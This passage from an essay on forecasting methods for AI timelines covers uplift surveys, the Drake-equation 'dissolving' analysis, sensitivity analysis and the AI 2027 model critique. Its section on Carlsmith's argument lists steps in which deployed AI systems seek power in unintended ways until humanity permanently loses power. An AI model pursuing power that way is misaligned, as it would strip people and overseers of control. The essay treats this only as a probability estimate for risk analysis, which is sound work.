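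In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' labour, so she infers that the labour must have sped up 4 to 9 times at first, and about 10 times by now because ideas get harder to find. That agrees with the Slack polls, but it assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have bought more compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he puts AI's share of the speed-up below half once that is counted.

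The table shows the wait that the three-input formula gives for each figure, using Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and 20x target. Each wait starts on the date of the estimate.

| Estimate | Uplift | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, developer experiment | 1.04x–1.2x | 33–44 |
| Tadepalli, from OpenAI's survey (against GPT-5.2) | 1.3x | 30 |
| Redwood Research, Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 1.55x | 26 |
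| METR survey, value of work | 1.4x–2x | 21–28 |
| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5x | 18 |
| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 4x | 13 |
| Cotra, from the overall pace | 10x | 5 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12x | 4 |

The two ends differ even more in full simulations. If present uplift is centred on 1.3x, and the part above 1x is uncertain by a factor of two either way, the 90% range puts the Automated Coder about 17 to 52 months away. With the same relative uncertainty around 12x, the Automated Coder has already arrived in about 18% of runs, because the present uplift drawn is above the target.

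Neither end is a good input for late 2026, because the experiment mostly missed the people who benefit most and the polls probably measured something closer to task speed than to value. A 90% range of 1.5x to 6x covers most of the estimates between them and gives Cotra's reasoning a little weight. That range produces a median wait of about 18 months from November 2026, or May 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 7 to 35 months.

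Anyone who prefers the 12x figure would also have to raise the target. Anthropic's staff gave that answer while the company still wanted its human engineers, so staff polled the same way after an Automated Coder arrived would presumably give a figure far above 20x.

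## What changes when whole distributions are combined instead of best guesses?

In the three-input forecast, combining whole distributions gives nearly the same middle value as combining best guesses, about 21 months. Combining best guesses works much worse for estimating how likely an extreme outcome is, especially if the answer is a product of many uncertain factors.

The standard example is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which is about the physicist Enrico Fermi's 1950 question of why, with so many stars, nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Astronomers usually approach this question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Most users enter a single number for each factor.

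To show the effect of combining whole distributions, Sandberg and his colleagues invented a simpler equation with nine factors, whose product is the chance that a given star has a civilisation. Each factor is unknown, but equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and nine of these multiplied together make one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

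The average is the same in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. But individual runs range from almost no civilisations to 51,200. The median is only about 9, and a few runs with crowded galaxies pull the average above it.

The best-guess calculation wrongly gives each star a separate one-in-a-billion chance, which makes 100 billion failures in a row practically impossible. The stars all share the same unknown factors, so if life rarely begins, the chance is low for every star.

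The effect also appears with published estimates. Sandberg and his colleagues collected the values that scientists had published for each factor in the Drake equation, picked one at random for every factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, yet 30% of the results were below one. This method measures how much scientists disagree, which is a rough proxy for how uncertain they ought to be. The true uncertainty may be much greater, since estimates of how easily life begins could be wrong by 200 orders of magnitude.

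### Carlsmith's six steps

People often estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by multiplying probabilities in the same way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six conditions to estimate the risk by 2070, with each probability assuming that all the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
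| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

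The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't fit the list. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps. Modest increases in the first five numbers, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to bring the product above 10%. Anyone who thinks the first condition is nearly certain, which is easier to believe in 2026 than it was in 2021, gets 8% from the other five.

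Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the steps, which gave totals from about 1% to 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. These ranges seem to be a reason to put a distribution on each step, but doing so would not necessarily shrink the risk the way it shrank the chance of a crowded galaxy.

Combining whole distributions doesn't by itself change the probability of an event that can happen only once. If an argument has two steps, and each is independently equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the best guess for each is 50% and the product is 25%. In a simulation, a quarter of the runs give 81%, half give 9% and a quarter give 1%. Three runs in four are far below 25%, but the average is still 25%, which is the right figure for betting on whether the event will happen. A one-off catastrophe is like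 a single star in the toy galaxy, whose chance of having a civilisation was one in a billion with or without distributions.

### Distributions on the steps

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued the opposite in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. Bates applied the method of Sandberg and his colleagues to a survey of 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The respondents were asked to assume that AGI had been invented and to give probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, then multiplied the answers.

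About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% of runs gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate. Multiplying the survey's typical answers had given 18.7%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the geometric mean of 5,000 odds is the 5,000th root of their product. A run with a very low probability pulls this figure down sharply. The ordinary average of the same runs was 9.6%.

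Readers objected that people should bet using the ordinary average of the probabilities rather than the geometric mean of the odds, and an example Bates gave in the discussion supports them. A buyer hears that houses in a neighbourhood have about a 10% chance of fire each year. Then a builder explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the others about 1%. An insurer covering the whole neighbourhood still has to base its premiums on 10%. If it used the geometric mean of the odds, about 2%, it would soon go bankrupt. Bates is right that the split still matters to the buyer, who now has a good reason to find out who did the wiring.

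Using distributions did not cause the drop from 18.7% to 9.6% either. The higher figure came from averaging each step's answers as odds, which gives a lot of weight to people who answered 99%. When Bates multiplied the ordinary averages of the answers to each step, without any simulation, he got 9.7%.

The more serious problem is that his simulation mixed different people's answers. One reader imagined two respondents, one who puts every step at 10% and another who puts every step at 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each run instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one 10% answer. Few people would give such a mixture, since someone who thinks AI will be hard to control at one step probably thinks so at the next.

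When Bates checked this by keeping each respondent's six answers together, the average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, but the geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Dropping the top and bottom tenth of answers for each step raised the geometric mean to about 7%. The 1.6% depends on the type of average, a few very low answers and the shuffling, so I would not use it as an estimate of the risk. The survey does show that people who worry about AI disagree enormously, and that most of the spread in their estimates can be below the average.

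### The multiple-stage fallacy

Another objection is to multiplying the probabilities of steps at all, whether they are single numbers or distributions. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%, and Trump went on to win it. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from the early free-for-all through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which makes 1.6% overall.

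The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that people tend to estimate later stages without properly imagining that the earlier ones have happened, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If six stages each have a true probability of 90% and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the combined estimate falls from 53% to 26%.

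One surprising nomination proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, makes a more careful case against Silver's estimate. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%. The entry argues that Silver's mistake was to assume that if Trump won the first four stages, he would still be a weak candidate in the fifth.

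An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Trump was a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that he was a strong one, with a 90% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times what Silver's method of multiplying six 50% chances gives, because a strong candidate is strong at every stage. After four wins he is very likely a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 72%.

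Silver came to a similar view. According to Fortune (2016), he was still giving Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January. In his review that May, quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he said that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. The Advocate quotes him admitting that the early figures were "subjective odds", educated guesses that didn't come from a statistical model.

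Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning in stages. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that all his probabilities had been conditional, that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. He also found that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they made failure 75% likely, and he corrected this.

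Kaufman's best evidence for the method is that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate the share of people who continue at each step and multiply the shares, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure every step on thousands of customers, so their success is weaker evidence that the method works for a chain of events nobody has seen. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time.

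Carlsmith had discussed these dangers in his paper. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, because he had become used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that stating a conclusion directly can hide how many conditions it depends on. That seems a good reply to Yudkowsky's advice, since the single number it leaves a forecaster with is at least as hard to examine. A forecaster can also manipulate a total upward by listing many separate routes to disaster. Ten unrelated routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs.

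### Inputs that move together

The galaxy, the survey and the nomination all turn on dependence, which means that learning one quantity changes what we should expect of another. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if high values tend to go with high values, negative if high values go with low ones, and zero for unrelated inputs. For a product of two inputs, X and Y, the effect on the average is exact:

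average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance

The covariance is the average of (X − its mean) × (Y − its mean), so it has the same sign as the correlation. This is why Bates's average rose when he stopped shuffling the answers.

The six-line Squiggle model for the Automated Coder draws the doubling time, the present uplift and the target independently, but there is reason to think they are related. If some parts of a software engineer's job, such as deciding what to build, are very hard to automate, uplift would grow more slowly. It would also be higher by the time a company could do without its engineers, because AI would by then be extremely fast at everything else. A long doubling time would therefore tend to go with a high target.

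If the logarithms of these two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the median wait stays at 21 months, but the 90% range widens from 11–38 months (July 2027 to October 2029) to 9–43 months (May 2027 to March 2030). The range widens because bad values now coincide more often, as do good ones, even though no single input has become more uncertain.

Dependence between inputs can also narrow a range. People who count uplift generously now will presumably also count it generously at the target. If the present uplift and the target have a correlation of 0.8, and the doubling time is again independent, the range is about 12 to 36 months, because the formula divides the target by the present uplift and their errors partly cancel.

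The most informative way to build in dependence between inputs is to model its cause. The modeller adds an input for how hard the remaining work is, draws it once per run, and calculates both the doubling time and the target from it. Readers can then argue about the cause, which is easier than arguing about a correlation coefficient.

Without a good theory of the cause, a modeller can make one input conditional on another. In the example above, a run that draws a doubling time of 8.3 months would draw its target from a distribution centred on an excess over 1x of about 33 instead of 19. A run that draws 3 months would use about 11. Carlsmith's probabilities are also conditional. He puts his third step at 40% given strong incentives to build the systems, but at 35% in the shorter version of his argument, which does not assume those incentives.

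A scenario mixture changes several inputs at once. Each run first draws a scenario and then uses that scenario's own distributions, as with the strong and weak versions of Trump. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that growth in computing power slows sharply, and that the doubling time is then centred on 10 months instead of 5. The median wait rises only from 21 to 23 months, but the 95th percentile rises from 38 to 55. That is hard to represent with a single lognormal distribution, and forecasters who give long tails often seem to have a mixture like this in mind.

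If none of these suits, a copula can link the inputs directly. This is a function that specifies how the percentiles of several inputs go together, while leaving each input's own distribution unchanged. With the most common type, the Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated values from a bell curve, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the input's distribution. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.8, the doubling time and the target both exceed their 95th percentiles in about 2.5% of runs, ten times as often as if they were unrelated. Other copulas link inputs mainly at the extremes, which suits quantities that are unrelated in normal times but move together in a crisis. There are almost never enough data on AI to choose between copulas, so modellers have to make this choice by judgement too.

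Many modellers leave out dependence between inputs. Thomas Kwa, for example, drew the inputs to METR's eight-input model independently. He notes that the model dates the automation of 99% of AI research after 2036 only if software improvements quickly become harder to find and each one automates little extra work. Those two conditions could easily share a cause, and if they do, late dates are more likely than in his simulation.

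### When methods agree

Forecasts can share causes of error just as inputs can. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends: time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs and had a computer calculate the dates, so he did not simply choose three dates that matched.

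But he chose the inputs to all three methods, and someone who expects fast progress will tend to choose inputs that imply it. The methods also run inside the same model. They differ in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, but they use the same projections of computing power and staff and the same formulas for how AI speeds up research. An error in those projections or formulas would move all three dates together.

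The evidence also overlaps. Kokotajlo's uplift figures draw on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue estimate draws on Anthropic's sales, so one unusually strong Anthropic model would raise both. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views and said it had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. But Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift formula before he set his uplift inputs.

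If three estimates have equally large and unrelated errors, the error of their average is 42% smaller than that of one estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is only 11% smaller, and averaging the three is about as accurate as having one and a quarter independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between these methods, but 0.7 does not seem high for one person's guesses in one model.

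The answer also seems to depend more on who supplies the inputs than on which trend they extrapolate. Lifland used the same three methods and put the Automated Coder at January 2030, 20 months later than the date the three-input formula gives with Kokotajlo's medians, although part of that gap is time Lifland added for mistakes in the model. Even where the group agreed, they may have shared an error, since METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was, on one reading, well above what any of them had expected.

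Kokotajlo also saw support in a fourth method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This method doesn't depend on the model, but the same group wrote the scenario and graded it. A forecaster who can choose either pace also has a good chance of getting a date close to the one he already expected.

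The agreement between the AI Futures Model and Kwa's is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa built his by simplifying the larger one. His result does show that the larger model's conclusions don't depend on its complexity, but it provides much less evidence that their shared inputs are right. In a stronger test, a different forecaster would use each method, choosing inputs without seeing the others' values or dates and using data from different companies where possible.

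## Which inputs matter most, and what is it worth to learn more about them?

A forecaster who wants to improve the three-input forecast could run a better uplift experiment, survey more staff to estimate the doubling time more precisely, or think harder about how much an Automated Coder would speed up programming. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when each input changes, so it shows which of these efforts would narrow the forecast most. Whether a narrower forecast is worth paying for depends on what somebody would do differently with it.

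### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test keeps two inputs at their medians and moves the third to each end of its 90% range.

| Input | Range | Months to Automated Coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3 to 8.3 months | 13 to 35 | 22 |
| Present uplift | 1.5x to 3x | 26 to 16 | 10 |
| Target uplift | 10.5x to 39x | 16 to 26 | 10 |

A tornado chart draws these differences as horizontal bars with the widest at the top, so it looks like a funnel cloud. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, draw two versions for a model of air pollution and strokes. The first holds the other inputs at their medians, as the table does. The second lets them vary and plots the average result, which is better because the modeller doesn't know their true values.

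Both versions still change one input at a time, so they don't show interactions, in which changing several inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the three delays in the table gives a worst case of 45 months, but the formula gives 52 when all three inputs are at their slow ends, because each extra doubling takes longer when the doubling time is long.

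Testing inputs one at a time misses more of the possible combinations as models gain inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every test point lies within a ball that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space. One-at-a-time tests are safe only if the model is linear, meaning that a change in an input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, only 7% of the models were clearly linear, yet 42% of the sensitivity analyses moved one input at a time.

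Modellers like to vary one input at a time because they can immediately see which input caused a change in the result. They also know that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs vary together. Saltelli and colleagues see that as a reason to vary all the inputs together, because they think doing so usually reveals a mistake in the model.

### Splitting the variance

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once, so the modeller only has to work out which input caused the spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the three-input forecast, the variance is about 72, which gives a standard deviation of 8.5 months.

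To find the share that belongs to the doubling time, the modeller can sort 10,000 finished runs by the doubling time each one drew and cut them into 50 groups of 200. Within a group the doubling time is nearly constant, so the group's average wait shows what that doubling time does once the other inputs have averaged out. These averages range from about 13 months to 35 for most groups, and their variance is about 50. Dividing 50 by 72 gives 69%. In symbols, with Y as the result and X as the input:

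share of X = variance of (average of Y given X) ÷ variance of Y

This share is called a first-order Sobol index. The present uplift and the target each account for 14%. The remaining 3% comes from interactions between the doubling time and the other two.

A model with three inputs has three pairs of inputs, one with ten has 45, as *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) points out, and the AI Futures Model, with 33, has 528. Modellers therefore usually report a total index for each input, which is its own share plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. The totals in the example are 72%, 15% and 15%. According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), a total index well above the first-order index indicates that an input interacts with others. Here the gap is small, so the tornado chart gave the right ranking.

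A 69% share means that learning the doubling time exactly would remove 69% of the variance on average. The standard deviation would fall by only about 45%, from 8.5 months to about 4.7, and how much the range narrowed would depend on the doubling time's value. If it turned out to be 5 months, the 90% range would shrink from 11–38 months to 14–28. If it turned out to be 8.3, the range would be 24–47, almost as wide as before. The AI Futures Project similarly warned a reader that another year of data should narrow its own forecast on average but could easily widen it, because a later predicted date spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

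The shares also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. Widening the range for present uplift from 1.5x–3x to 1.5x–6x, which fits the evidence from late 2026 better, cuts the doubling time's share to 46% and raises present uplift's share to 36%. If a modeller is overconfident about an input and gives it too narrow a range, it will look less important than it is. The shares add up cleanly only when the inputs are independent. If a long doubling time tends to go with a high target, some of the variance comes from both together, and no formula can determine how much is due to each.

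### What moves the published models

In METR's eight-input model, Kwa varied each input while drawing the others from their distributions, and plotted the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. The two inputs that moved the median most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much more efficient software has to become for AI to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73%.

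Neither input alone moves the median very far. If improvements become harder to find at nearly the fastest rate Kwa considers, the median slips from 2032 to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if the required efficiency gain exceeds 37-fold, which is well towards the top of Kwa's range.

The chart also shows that it makes surprisingly little difference to the results whether research depends more on labour or on computing power, because both grow fast in the model, labour through automation and computing power through investment.

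The larger AI Futures Model originally depended much more on a single input. The model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, and this input set how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Kwa found that changing it could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

Two people who disagree only about this input can get forecasts 21 years apart, so arguing about the other 32 is mostly a waste of time until they have discussed it. The result doesn't show that 2049 is likely, because this kind of sweep plots extreme values as prominently as sensible ones. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this input precisely.

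The effect of the time-horizon trend's shape also depends on the other inputs. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reported that making every doubling equally hard, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the date moved up to 2030. He doubted that he should hold the other inputs fixed, because someone who changes the trend's shape also changes what a given horizon means and should reconsider which horizon an Automated Coder needs. Jackson and colleagues handle the same difficulty in their pollution model by moving four closely related inputs together, which seems the right approach here too.

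That required horizon was the other weak point. Kokotajlo wondered in the same post whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or 41 months at four months per doubling. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new data, these changes moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

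The modellers responded to this sensitivity by adding the methods based on uplift and revenue. Each forecaster at the AI Futures Project now weights the three methods, and uplift gets the most weight. One reason is that its target is easier to guess. Moving the target across its whole range changed the three-input forecast by only 10 months. The other reason is that the part of uplift above 1x seems to grow closer to exponentially, so the shape of the trend matters less.

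The change has a drawback, because METR can measure a time horizon much more reliably than anyone has measured uplift. But a good experiment could establish the uplift at companies today within months, whereas nobody can run an experiment on what time horizon a future Automated Coder will have.

### What an answer is worth

Knowing which input causes most of the uncertainty is not enough to decide whether to study it. Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. The first improves the monitoring of today's AI coding agents, and is worth $10 million if an Automated Coder arrives within two years and nothing otherwise. The second trains new researchers, and is worth $10 million if the Automated Coder takes longer and nothing if it doesn't. The Automated Coder arrives within two years in 65% of runs of the three-input forecast, so the monitoring grant is worth $6.5 million on average and the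 training grant $3.5 million. The funder should choose monitoring.

If the funder could learn the arrival date before choosing, they would always pick the right grant and get $10 million, which is $3.5 million more than they can expect without knowing the date. This difference is the expected value of perfect information, and no study can be worth more than that to this funder.

The expected value of partial perfect information is the same calculation for one input. The modeller draws a doubling time, finds which grant has the higher average payoff across runs with that doubling time, records that payoff, and repeats this for thousands of draws. Training is the better grant when the doubling time is above about 5.6 months, which is the case in about a third of draws. Choosing this way brings in $8.35 million on average, $1.85 million more than choosing without knowing the doubling time, so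 learning it is worth $1.85 million.

Learning the present uplift is worth only about $0.25 million. It would change the decision if uplift turned out to be below about 1.7x, which happens one time in six, but even then the training grant is usually only slightly better. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, recommended this kind of measure to doctors because the alternatives counted only how likely a decision was to change, not how much the change was worth. Here, learning the doubling time is twice as likely to change the decision as learning the present uplift, but it is worth about seven times as much.

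Suppose the dividing line is five years instead of two, because the second grant sets up a doctoral programme that takes that long to produce its first graduates. The forecast is the same, and the doubling time still accounts for 69% of its variance.

| What the funder learns | Share of variance | Worth if the dividing line is two years | Worth if it is five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 14% | $0.25 million | almost nothing |
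| Doubling time | 69% | $1.85 million | about $1,000 |
| Everything | 100% | $3.5 million | about $16,000 |

The Automated Coder now arrives before the dividing line in 99.8% of runs. The funder would change their mind only if the doubling time were above 14 months, which has a probability of less than one in 2,000 under these ranges. A study could move the expected date by a year in either direction, and the funder would still choose monitoring.

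The variance share does measure the value of information for someone who only wants an accurate date. Jackson and colleagues show that if a study's benefit is how much it reduces the variance of an estimate, the value of partial perfect information is the numerator of the Sobol index. So a forecaster who wants to publish the most accurate median should work on the doubling time under either funder's circumstances.

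These figures are upper limits, because they assume that a study reveals an input exactly. The expected value of sample information measures what a real study with a given number of participants is worth, and it is lower. Delay lowers it further, since a funder who waits a year for an uplift experiment loses half of the two years in which the monitoring grant could have produced benefits. But one public study can inform many funders, and Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by everyone the decision affects. A study worth $0.25 million to one funder could easily be worth running if twenty funders face similar choices.

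Overconfident ranges also distort the value of information. In the five-year result, research on AI timelines looks nearly worthless to that funder, but only because the illustrative ranges leave almost no chance of a long wait. Lifland's own forecast has a much longer tail and puts the chance of an arrival after August 2031 between 10% and 50%. Even at 10%, perfect information would be worth $1 million to the same funder, about 60 times the figure in the table.

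## How much depends on the curve chosen to extend a trend?

The three-input forecast assumes that the part of uplift above 1x doubles every five months until the Automated Coder arrives. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. The difference is small because the forecast covers only about four doublings. Over sixteen doublings, the same 10% can halve the wait. The best-known dispute about AI timelines was largely about such a case.

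*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, used two methods to estimate when a leading company would have a Superhuman Coder. The forecast defined this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company also had to be able to run 30 copies at that speed for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

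### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method starts from METR's measurement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. This was a compromise between the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it found for the most recent models.

Jurkovic's median for the horizon a Superhuman Coder would need was a month and a half of working time. Lifland's was ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Both gave probabilities to three shapes of growth. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He put the other 10% on growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

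In the superexponential case, with T₀ for the present doubling time, the doublings take T₀, 0.9T₀, 0.81T₀ and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives:

months for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds T₀ ÷ 0.1, which is 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives:

horizon = 15 minutes ÷ (1 − t/45)^6.58

The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around January 2029.

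A working year has 2,000 hours, so Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. The table shows how many months it would take to reach his requirement, Jurkovic's, and the top of Lifland's 80% range, before any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Exponential | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
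| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 29 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the horizon a Superhuman Coder requires differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. The required horizon is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, but it matters little to someone who accepts the superexponential curve.

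The simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release. It also let AI speed up its own development, so even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### The 15-nanosecond test

The most detailed criticism came in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It describes an experiment in which a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

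Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. On the exponential curve, these lengthen the wait for a ten-year horizon from 73 months to 234. On the superexponential curve, the wait grows only from 37 months to just under 45, because the total stays below 45 months however many doublings are added. The peak of the forecast came from the superexponential runs, so it barely moved.

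AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the test shortens the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the doubling time unchanged. If doublings get faster as AIs become more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Running the 10% rule backwards gives a doubling time of about 16 years at a 15-nanosecond horizon, and about 160 years to get from there to 15 minutes. Those figures are sensible for such an unrealistic starting horizon, and I think the reply is right on this narrow point.

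But the test also shows that the superexponential dates depended very little on the measured horizon and almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10%. With 5% instead of 10%, the wait for a ten-year horizon is 51 months, and with 15% it is 28. Yet the original model gave no range for the 10%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he had set it crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable.

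Lifland added a range in a May 2025 update, which moved the median by only one month. The objection still matters because values above and below 10% move the date in opposite directions and mostly affect how wide the forecast is. titotal also objected that the starting horizon had no range, but that matters much less. If the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the exponential wait grows by 4.5 months and the superexponential one by less than a month.

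### The bugs

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 to see whether it matched the past. The median superexponential curve fitted METR's older measurements badly. The part of the model that represents AI's help with research gave a speed of about 0.6x for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The speed of research was supposed to rise smoothly from about 1.1x in 2025 to 8.5x, Lifland's median estimate of the speed when the Superhuman Coder arrives. The part above 1x was meant to grow by equal factors, which gives 1.87x at the halfway point. The code did not subtract 1 first, so it got 3.06x. Correcting the mistake made the median forecast nine months later. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted the past much better, although the AI Futures Project admitted that this was luck, since nobody had checked the fit before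 publication.

Another outside reviewer, Peter Johnson, prompted Lifland to make a larger correction, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. This moved the median about 13 months later. Together with smaller changes in the May update, it moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the nine-month bug then moved it to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

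All these corrections concerned how much AI speeds up research and left the superexponential curve in place. The 10% rule and the speed-up from AI both make horizons grow faster than exponentially, so a modeller who overestimates one can still get a plausible curve by underestimating the other.

The scenario's own graph also had problems. It showed METR's data with a smooth curve rising to 2027, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later described new data points as consistent with that curve. titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the model, and that its caption gave a 15% reduction in each successive doubling time when the model used 10%. The team agreed that it should have used a real run, and later found that the code behind the graph had not applied even the 15% correctly. The team also pointed out that a typical run of the model rose more slowly in 2025, so plotting one would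 have made the new data look like stronger support. That may be true, but readers who judged the forecast by the graph were judging a curve the model had not produced.

### Benchmarks and gaps

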